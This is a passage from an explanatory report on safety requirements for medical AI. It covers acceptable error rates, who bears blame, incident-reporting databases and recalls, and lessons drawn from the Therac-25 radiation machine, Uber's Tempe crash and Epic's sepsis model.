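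| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Staff would accept from AI (average of 44 people) | 6.8% |
| Staff would accept from human readers | 11.3% |
| Human readers in earlier research | 10–14% |
| The same software in an earlier test | 13% |

The staff's limit for AI would have ruled out the software, and the human readers as well.

The evidence for a difference between the two limits is weaker than it looks. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that including this person would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3 and make it statistically insignificant. Everyone also answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

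However, other studies have similar findings. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women told interviewers that they could forgive a radiologist for missing a cancer because humans make mistakes, but most expected technology not to make any. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports a survey of 3,086 people, representative of private households in Germany. They thought algorithms for judging borrowers and predicting reoffending made fewer errors than they really do, and would accept even fewer than they thought the algorithms made. For self-driving cars, *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues, which found that being as safe as human drivers was far from enough to make the cars acceptable. It also cites a 2018 study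 in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed the cars more favourably than drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists have more to gain from safer cars because human drivers' mistakes are especially dangerous to people outside a car.

The double standard nearly disappeared when researchers asked differently. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked options that each combined an error rate, a speed, a decision-maker and a possible second check. They cared most about the error rate and having a check, and little about whether a human or an AI made the decision or whether the checker was human. A ranking shows what people would trade for perfection, which they can demand without giving anything up when asked only about machine errors.

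Experience with a system can also change which errors people accept. Before an NHS service introduced software that flags urgent chest X-rays, radiologists and radiographers expected false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers. After using it, few of them found the number of false alarms acceptable, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*.

### Whether these preferences should set the limit

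Using such a preference as the limit can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose doctors misread 12% of knee X-rays and a model misreads 9%. A department that required AI to have an error rate of 6.8% or less would reject the model, keep relying on doctors, and misread 30 more X-rays in every thousand. The German survey gives another reason for caution, since many people base their limits on a mistaken idea of how accurate algorithms already are.

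Some of the reasons for the preference are sound, though. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that a radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers, while a fault in a model repeats wherever the model runs. The average harm may be the same, but the worst case is much larger. That justifies a wider safety margin, separate tests at each hospital and a quick way to switch the model off, but it does not establish that 6.8% is the right error rate.

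Lenskjold and colleagues lean the other way. They answer their title's question with "Not necessarily", provided the software meets a reasonable standard and helps short-staffed departments, and they ask whether a slightly less accurate machine might be worth having if it reduced the workload. Under the ethics argument, this depends on who benefits from the saved time. If only the department does, patients bear the extra errors and get nothing in return. Participants in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* welcomed faster reading only if it meant shorter waits, earlier detection or more time with their doctors. A hospital that accepts a less accurate model to save time should therefore have to show that waiting times fall.

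Governments have long set limits on risk without asking the public how much risk is acceptable. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that setting a speed limit already involves weighing risk against the flow of traffic, and treats the current safety of human drivers as an initial guide for autonomous vehicles. Current performance is a sensible starting point in medicine too. Surveys can then show which changes from that baseline people want, and a team can adopt those with good reasons behind them.

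### Who takes the blame

Patients often expect a doctor to make the final decision when AI is used in their care. Most of the groups in Richardson and colleagues' study wanted this, and one participant said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool." But the clinician may then be blamed for errors that nobody in that position could have prevented. Porter and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person held responsible for something they barely control. The term compares that person to the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash.

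Habli and colleagues explain the problem using two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility, which is separate from legal liability. A person must control an action and understand it well enough to foresee its likely consequences. A doctor who approves the AI Clinician's dose meets both conditions for the approval itself. But the doctor cannot change how the system reached that dose and usually can't find out, and a heavy workload makes the dose harder to question.

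One reply is that doctors already rely on laboratory tests and colleagues' opinions that they can't fully check, and still answer for how they use them. Accountability also discourages carelessness and gives patients a reason to trust their doctors. These points support holding doctors responsible for careless approvals, but not for every wrong one. If a safety case relies on doctors stopping 83% of unsafe recommendations, as they did in the simulated ward, it expects competent doctors to approve the other 17%, so a hospital that disciplines a doctor over one of those approvals is punishing the performance that the safety case predicted.

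Habli and colleagues would include developers and safety engineers in assessments of blame. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because none of these people firmly controls or fully understands the system's decisions. Sharing blame widely could also leave nobody feeling responsible. Dividing it by decision before anything goes wrong would help. The developer would answer for the training data, the person who approved the alert threshold for that threshold, and the hospital for giving doctors enough time to check. Design can also reduce the problem. Porter and colleagues suggest that a failing robo-taxi should stop safely before it hands control to anyone, so that a passenger doesn't become the responsible driver two seconds before a crash.

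### Settling conflicts, and who is missing

Patients, clinicians, developers and managers often want different things from the same system. Porter and colleagues would bring them or their representatives together to discuss the tables of benefits, risks and limits on autonomy. The participants move between their reactions to particular cases, general principles, and technical, legal or financial facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with it, also proposed that people choose as if they did not know their own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that real participants could do this. They prefer strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful participants from simply defending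 their interests.

They don't explain what happens if the group never agrees, and a manager with a budget can usually keep negotiating longer than a patient who has taken a day off work to attend. It helps to turn the dispute into a specific trade-off. Suppose a lower alert threshold for the chest X-ray software would find five more cancers in 10,000 X-rays and cause 600 more false alarms. The developer can supply those figures, and the group can then discuss whether finding one more cancer is worth 120 more false alarms, who would check them, and which other patients would wait longer as a result. If some members still disagree, the safety case should record their objection and the reason for overruling it, so that a later reviewer can check whether they were right.

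A procedure for weighing concerns can't account for one that no participant has. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the social dimensions of AI integration in healthcare*, interviewed 38 people in Tübingen, Germany, and sorted the problems they raised into eight kinds. Clinicians, lecturers and students mentioned all eight. None of the six AI experts mentioned the effect on medical decisions or on the relationship between doctor and patient, and none of the seven institutional leaders and staff mentioned the difficulty of making a system work in clinical practice. With groups this small, the fact that nobody mentioned a problem is weak evidence that they don't care about it, but a requirements meeting of only developers and managers could easily miss the same subjects.

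Moldt and colleagues left patients out because they were studying education and professional work. Richardson and colleagues' focus groups suggest what patients might have added. Participants feared that insurers would pay only for treatments the AI recommended, or would use its predictions to raise their premiums. One worried that a model would learn from doctors to blame every symptom on a patient's weight. The participants were hardly typical patients, since 93% were white, nearly half had worked in healthcare or health science, and none reported that AI had ever affected their own care. The infusion-pump interviews included only four former patients, so they covered an even narrower range of patient views.

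Patients also know things about their data that nobody else does. Several of Richardson and colleagues' participants distrusted models trained on medical records because they had found mistakes in their own, and one had seen procedures listed that never took place. A developer would take such an entry as fact, and a doctor who had just met the patient probably would too. A team that heard this could require that patients be able to see the main facts a model used about them, and that staff correct any errors and rerun the model before anyone acts on its advice.

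## Where records of past failures come from

AMLAS lists the study of similar systems, and of how they failed, among the grounds for an opinion on acceptable risk. To study those failures, an engineer first has to find records of them, and no single collection covers medical AI. Someone working on the sepsis adviser could search all of these:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
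| Reports to a device regulator | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, with a short account of each | How often people used the device, and usually what the model contributed |
| Recall notices | The product, the manufacturer's stated cause, the number of units | Faults fixed in an ordinary software update |
| National patient-safety reports, such as those NHS staff file | Incidents and near misses in everyday care | Software that staff did not know was involved |
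| Accident investigations | A detailed reconstruction of one event | How common such events are |
| AI Incident Database | Public accounts of harm from AI of every kind, grouped by incident | Failures that never became public |
| OECD's incident monitor | News stories about AI incidents, collected and sorted automatically | Failures that no journalist covered |
| Published trials | Results for a known number of patients | Very rare harms, and trials nobody published |
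| Shared hazard logs | Hazards, causes and controls that a manufacturer foresaw | Whether any of them ever happened |

The two collections of AI incidents help a team find kinds of failure it had not thought of, including some from outside medicine. They are a poor guide to failures in hospital care, because newspapers are far more likely to report a crash on a public road than a wrong dose on a ward. Hazard logs fit hospital software much better, but manufacturers generally give them to customers without publishing them.

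### Reports to the American regulator

Most published counts of failures in medical AI come from MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports on medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

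The FDA has been replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it launched in March 2026. AEMS brings together reports on drugs, devices and other products and publishes them in real time. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) gave the end of May as the date for adding devices, and Chen's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026) described MAUDE as replaced by early June. In its announcement, the FDA promised faster publication and easier searching but mentioned no new questions about AI.

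### What the reports on AI devices describe

MAUDE has no label for devices that use machine learning, so researchers match reports to lists of such devices by name or approval number. Their totals differ a lot. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counts 489 reports on 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) gives a total of at least 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025.

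In the most detailed analysis, researchers read and classified, one at a time, 266 reports on 25 devices from January 2015 to October 2021. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) notes that 16% of the reports described actual harm. Most of the others described hazards that could have hurt someone in different circumstances. The researchers also classified each report by where the problem arose, though the published category counts add up to 265, not 266.

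| Where the problem arose | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Getting data into the device | 218 | 82% |
| Inside the device, including 25 algorithm errors | 28 | 11% |
| Showing the output | 1 | Under 1% |
| The user's settings, positioning or handling | 11 | 4% |
| Use for something the device was not meant to do | 7 | 3% |

Although 218 of the 266 reports of medical AI failures (about four-fifths) involved data problems, only 15, or about 6% of the total, concerned faulty data reaching the algorithm. In the other 203, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical faults in a single model of mammography machine, such as an arm that moved unexpectedly or a plate that came loose. That model accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Among the other 82, algorithm errors could make up as much as 30% (25 reports).

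Problems with use were rare, but 10 of the 18 reports of them (56%) involved harm to a patient, compared with 13% of the reports of device problems. Part of this difference probably comes from the reporting rules. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but a nurse who enters a wrong setting and corrects it in time has not seen a malfunction, so there may be nothing to report. Harmless mistakes by users would then be missing from the data, which would raise the share of reported use problems that involve harm.

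Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and their view of the cause affects the classification. In five reports, for example, a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack. The manufacturer attributed these events to use error because the monitor detects irregular rhythms and can't detect heart attacks. A safety engineer would more likely call this a foreseeable hazard of selling a heart monitor to people with chest pain.

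A few products also dominate Babic and colleagues' data, though different ones. A system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of the 943 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63%. The four largest product categories in their table contain 82% of the reports, which does not support their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%.

The "typical" failure of an AI device depends heavily on which products a researcher counts as AI. The researchers who read the 266 reports left out blood glucose meters because they found no sign in the approval documents that the meters used machine learning. Babic and colleagues included one, and it supplied 29% of their reports. Engineers will usually learn more from 20 reports on devices like the one they are building than from any of these totals.

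### Recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer withdraws or corrects a product. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance for sale, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route.

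Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. They also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for problems with each device. They found nothing in either source for 826 devices, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of these, just over half of all the recalled devices. Finding no reports or notices is therefore weak evidence that a similar product is safe.

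Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with use triggered recalls most often, because reports or notices cited them for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than any other kind of problem. But this shows only that those devices had both a use problem and a recall. In a separate set of 162 recalls of AI devices, manufacturers blamed software design for 68 and use error for only two, while 37 were still under investigation. The two findings are compatible, because a manufacturer can fix software through a recall but can't fix a user's mistake that way. An engineer who searched only recalls would find many design faults but hardly any of the misunderstandings that lead people to misuse a device.

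Both teams checked whether manufacturers had tested the recalled devices on patients or patient data. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues found that devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The link is plausible, but it weakened once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices. Devices with no information about a study then had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no difference.

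### Why a count is not a rate

The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate rates or to compare devices. The reason is easy to see if R is the number of reports, N the number of times people used the device, p the chance of a failure on each use, and r the share of failures that someone reports:

R = N × p × r

MAUDE gives only the number of reports, not how often a device was used or what share of its failures were reported. Suppose a device has 40 reports. If people used it 100,000 times and reported a tenth of the failures, it failed once in every 250 uses. If they used it a million times and reported half the failures, it failed once in every 12,500 uses. The same 40 reports therefore fit two failure rates that differ by a factor of 50. Babic and colleagues point out that a long list of reports may even reflect a careful manufacturer.

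The reported share, r, is probably low and certainly uneven. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, staff may not connect an injury with a device, may not know how to report it, or may work where reporting isn't customary. Manufacturers don't always report properly either. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, describes research that found at least 12,000 uncounted adverse events after the FDA let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate or late information. That figure covers devices in general, not just those with AI.

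Harm from an advisory system is especially easy to miss because it looks like an ordinary clinical error. If the AI Clinician recommended too much vasopressor and a doctor accepted the dose, the patient's notes would show a doctor's order. The patient would already be very ill, so colleagues might not suspect the dose. If they did, they would probably report a prescribing error and would have no reason to mention the software.

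Some failures also can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues describe a model that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since it left a 20% chance of that outcome. The fault would be clear only across many patients, for example if the model gave 80% to each of 100 patients and just 30 had the disease. No individual doctor would see that pattern. People also wouldn't report software that doctors find useless and ignore.

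The forms are also incomplete. The date was missing from 32% of Babic and colleagues' reports, compared with 22% for devices in general, and none gave the location. Even the classification of deaths is unreliable. Both reports classified as deaths described deaths that the callers did not link to the device. Among the 266 earlier reports, one blamed insulin-dosing software for a death but was not classified as a death, so an engineer who filtered the database for deaths would have missed it.

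The reports are still useful. A single credible account is enough to put a hazard in the log, however often the hazard actually occurs, but the likelihood rating has to come from another source.

### What trials add

A trial supplies the missing number because researchers know how many patients took part. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of a language model that advised staff in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

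An engineer needs both results. The review shows how often bad advice reached the record, which no regulator's database could have shown. The trial suggests that the advice did not make patients noticeably worse overall, but it can't rule out rare, serious harm. Even if all 9,691 patients had been treated with the tool's help and none had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 3,200.

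Few AI medical devices have trials that can be searched for past failures. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only 12 had posted results. The absence of published bad results is therefore very weak evidence that the devices have not failed.

### Reviewing one failure in depth

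Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they go through a case that went badly and try to learn from it without blaming anyone. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose the same for errors and near misses that involve AI. One of their examples is a woman with rheumatoid arthritis who asks a new doctor for more methotrexate. Patients with this disease normally take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. Her old records don't give the frequency, her pill bottle says "daily", and a language model recommends a daily refill. A review of the case would go roughly like this:

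1. **Case intake.** The doctor fills in a form with the setting, the tool, the information it received, its answer, the answer that would have been safe, and the possible harm.
2. **Preserved evidence.** The hospital saves the exact input and output, the model's version and the logs, since an update may make the answer impossible to reproduce.
3. **Reconstruction.** Investigators find out whether the hospital had approved the tool for refills, how the doctor used it, where the word "daily" came from, and whether existing checks should have caught it. If the logs are missing, the review goes ahead and treats the gap as a weakness to fix.
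4. **Attribution.** Clinicians, safety staff and computing staff trace where the risk entered and how it spread, instead of choosing between the doctor and the model. They record a trigger (incomplete records and a wrong label), a mechanism (the model trusted the label) and the effect on care (an unsafe recommendation).
5. **Tracked corrections.** Each correction gets an owner, a deadline and a follow-up. For methotrexate, these include a fixed software rule that checks the frequency, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

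The review collects much of what MAUDE lacks:

| What an engineer wants to know | MAUDE | AI Morbidity and Mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model was running | No separate field | Investigators record it |
| What the model received and produced | Only if the reporter describes it | On the intake form |
| What the clinician did with the output | Only if the reporter describes it | Required in the text, but missing from the form |
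| How many times people used the tool | No | No |

The gap in the third row matters because nobody can attribute an error fairly without knowing whether the doctor accepted, changed or ignored the advice. Mui and colleagues list the action taken among the minimum facts to collect, so they could fill the gap by adding one line to the form. For the last row, Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest that incident reports include the number of uses wherever someone can define it. A hospital could often get that number from the software's logs.

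No hospital appears to have tried the method yet. Mui and colleagues applied it to five constructed cases, all about medication. Two of the researchers classified each case separately and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their agreement is weak evidence, because both had helped to design the method and each case contained one textbook mistake. The categories were also open descriptions, and it is unclear how similar two descriptions had to be to count as agreement. The cases involved no real patients, missing logs or uncooperative suppliers, so the exercise tested little besides classification, and reconstruction and follow-up will probably be harder.

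The method also depends on someone noticing that AI was involved, a limitation that Mui and colleagues acknowledge. Hospitals could reduce this dependence by checking a random sample of cases in which staff used the tool, including those that seemed to go well. The Kenyan reviewers found their 115 harmful recommendations by going through consultations this way.

Confidentiality is another difficulty. In the United States, legal protections let a hospital keep such reviews private. This makes staff more likely to speak openly, but it also prevents an engineer at another company from reading the findings. Mui and colleagues suggest sharing cases with the patients' identities removed, which would be the most valuable part of the proposal for someone writing requirements.

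### Reporting duties and new schemes

Manufacturers in Europe have duties similar to those in the United States. EU law requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Reporting through EUDAMED, the EU's shared device database, is expected to become mandatory once the relevant module is running, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*. That should make it easier to compare countries, which now requires adapting the search to each regulator's database. The naming systems for devices also have no codes for AI. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 normally give manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident. Clinicians and patients there can report voluntarily through the Yellow Card scheme.

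The AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. For medical devices, this duty is limited to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because device law already covers injuries. A model that misses more kidney injuries in women than in men could conceivably fall under both laws, but only if someone has compared its results by sex.

All of these duties apply only to medical devices. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on a phone usually isn't one, so its mistakes may never be reported to a regulator. Mui and colleagues propose that hospitals review such cases anyway and treat the use of an unapproved tool as part of the failure. In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how to monitor products after they go on sale, but the paper covers only medical devices.

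In November 2026, the American patient-safety organisation ECRI announced that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop the method. If those hospitals also count how often staff use each device, the project could produce real failure rates. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide, when they buy an AI device, how they will detect its failures and who has the authority to switch it off.

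## Drawing requirements from the failures of similar systems

A failure report describes what went wrong with somebody else's product. To get from there to a requirement for a new one, an engineer has to take six steps:

1. Establish what happened, from the most direct record available.
2. Separate the particular fault from the general cause behind it.
3. Judge whether the new system shares the conditions that turned the fault into harm.
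4. State the hazard as it would arise in the new system.
5. Write the requirement.
6. Decide what evidence would show that the system meets it.

The third step depends on what "similar" means. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a US Air Force rule that required space contractors to report failures from earlier missions and from other systems with similar hardware. But two systems can also be alike in their function, users, setting, technology, or failure mechanism (how a fault leads to an injury). The table compares the sepsis dosing adviser with four systems that failed or disappointed.

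| System | Function | Users | Setting | Technology | Failure mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis dosing adviser | Recommends drug doses | Doctors | Intensive care | Reinforcement learning | – |
| Therac-25 | Delivers radiation | Machine operators | Cancer clinics | Hand-written software | Nothing independent of the software could stop an overdose |
| Uber's test car | Drives | One safety driver | Public roads | Learned and hand-written software | The last safeguard was a person with little to do |
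| Epic's sepsis model | Warns of sepsis | Ward staff | Hospitals | Statistical model | The developer's results did not hold at a new hospital |
| Copenhagen's call model | Flags cardiac arrests | Dispatchers | Emergency call centre | Speech recognition and machine learning | Alerts did not clearly change what people did |

On the first four comparisons, Epic's model is the most similar to the adviser, and the car has almost nothing in common with the adviser. The Therac-25 shows why the failure mechanism matters more than the other four.

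### Therac-25: a missing safeguard

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed most of the beam before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the filter into place. If the machine produced the strong beam without the filter, the patient received all of it.

Hospitals had only 11 Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, yet the machines massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes one case in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. Such stops were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months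 later. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 in under a second.

The specific fault in the Therac-25 was that its software could miss a correction typed quickly. The general cause was that the manufacturer, AECL, had replaced many of the usual hardware interlocks with software checks, so a software error could harm a patient without any hardware to stop it. The older Therac-20 had the same software error but injured nobody, because it still had its interlocks.

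The Therac-20 and Therac-25 did the same job for the same kinds of users and clinics, and shared some code. Anyone who judged similarity by those features would have taken the Therac-20's good record as evidence that the Therac-25 was safe. A better test is to imagine the old fault occurring in the new system and ask what would stop the fault from hurting someone.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion and gave no justification. If that was the probability per treatment, clinics giving a million treatments a year would see one such error every 250 years on average.

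The sepsis adviser partly passes the test, because a doctor and a nurse stand between the model and the patient. A hospital that let the model control the pump directly would remove both. A fault in the model could then drive the infusion to a dangerous rate, with nothing else to prevent it. One possible requirement is: "A limiter that shares no code, sensors or processor with the dosing model shall refuse any rate above the prescriber's maximum." Engineers could check this by making the model request 1,000 excessive rates, crashing it during some of the requests, and counting any that get through. Leveson and Turner describe a similar safeguard that AECL eventually added, a separate hardware circuit that would halt the beam after one pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation.

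### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the car's software classified her.

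| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
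| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to delay braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The design also ruled out hard braking that would soften a collision but not prevent it. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, but it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

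A rough calculation suggests that a requirement against delays would have done little to prevent her death. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was travelling at about u = 19.3 metres per second and was about d = 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. With constant deceleration a, its speed v at the point of impact would follow from v² = u² − 2ad.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
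|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate, within Uber's limits on force and on how quickly force could build | 30–35 mph |
| Immediate, at Uber's maximum force (7 m/s²) from the start | 17 mph |
| Immediate, at everything the tyres and road allowed (about 9 m/s²) | The car stops just short of her |

Uber let deceleration increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. The last two rows are optimistic because real brakes also take time to build up force. Even so, removing the delay would have helped much more if Uber had also relaxed its limits on braking.

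Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its standard system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre's track trial with a dummy supported the same conclusion. As with the Therac-25, engineers had replaced an independent safeguard with software that did less.

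### The safety driver

That left only the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A team that read only the probable cause would conclude that it needs more conscientious drivers, and would overlook that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails and get worse as it improves. Uber had cut its crews from two people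 to one about five months before the crash. Its cars had cameras pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, offers a systematic way to move from such details to general causes. He gathered 48 reports on the crash, labelled every relevant factor in them, and repeatedly compared and merged the labels until he had five broad sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural. A team can use the list to check that it has looked beyond the software, but the list is less useful for writing requirements, because categories this broad would fit almost any accident and Macrae drew them from only one.

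A requirement drawn from a failure should be general enough to apply to other systems and specific enough to test. "A change of category shall not erase information the system already has" can be tested and applies well beyond cars. "Keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes from vehicle to bicycle" is too narrow, because it would fix only one fault in one car. "Manage safety risks adequately" applies everywhere but is too vague to test.

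The lesson of the Tempe crash applies to the AI Clinician, which ignores a patient's earlier states. Someone whose blood pressure stays near the border between two states could get a different dose each time it crosses. An engineer who started from the crash could therefore identify the sudden dose change that Jia and colleagues found in their workshop. Their remedy of giving the model the change in dose resembles Uber's later decision to keep the tracking history. A requirement might read: "When small changes in a patient's data move the patient back and forth between two states, the recommended dose shall not change by more than a set amount." Engineers could test this by altering real records slightly so that they cross the borders, then counting how often the dose changes by more than that amount.

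The driver's part in the crash suggests a requirement for the hospital: "Each month, the Clinical Safety Officer shall review how often doctors accept the model's doses unchanged, and how long they take to do so." As evidence, the hospital would have to show the reviews themselves and what it did about them, not just that it kept the data, since Uber already had the recordings.

### How lessons enter a standard

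UL 4600, an American standard for judging safety cases for autonomous vehicles, grew out of a conversation the month after the crash. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces it to an event on 26 April 2018, where a manager at Underwriters Laboratories, the standards body, approached the head of a safety company about a project after his talk on self-driving vehicles. The standard appeared in April 2020. The 31-expert panel that approved it included members from Uber and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group.

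Each clause of the standard sets a requirement and adds "prompt elements", things a team might otherwise forget, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre marks on fresh black tarmac. The panel graded the prompts from mandatory down to recommended. Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor, calls the prompts "Did you think of that?" questions. In UL's announcement, he describes the standard as a set of requirements and "safety lessons learned".

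A team doesn't have to build a car that handles every prompt, but it must justify leaving one out. UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle not intended to drive in snow. The safety case must still cover snow that nobody forecast, perhaps by arguing that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that this will happen rarely enough to be acceptable. Under the same rule, Uber could have said that its cars did not handle people crossing outside crosswalks, but it would then have had to explain why that was acceptable on city streets. Its test drivers told investigators that they occasionally met such people, and its training prepared drivers for them, but Uber had not made handling them a software requirement.

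UL 4600 excludes the alertness of human supervisors, and the road testing of prototypes wherever the safety argument relies on a person to supervise. It covers what the software should have done about Herzberg, but a company could follow it fully and still put a single bored driver behind the wheel. UL made these exclusions because the standard is about vehicles that need no supervision. But doctors do supervise dosing software, so a hospital that used UL 4600 as a model for that software would miss the lesson about supervision, which it most needs.

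The independent assessor can also be an employee of the company. Acceptable risk is another subject the standard excludes, so conformity doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. The standard's value depends partly on keeping it current. A principal contributor wrote in Safe Autonomy's 2021 *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that a new version was expected every year or two, and new editions followed in 2022 and 2023.

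### Epic's sepsis model: a figure that did not travel

Epic supplies many American hospitals with their patient-record software, and with it a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found 0.63. The counts at the alert threshold they examined show what that meant on the wards:

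| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight stays it flagged were false alarms. Doctors had already begun treating many of the patients it did find. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

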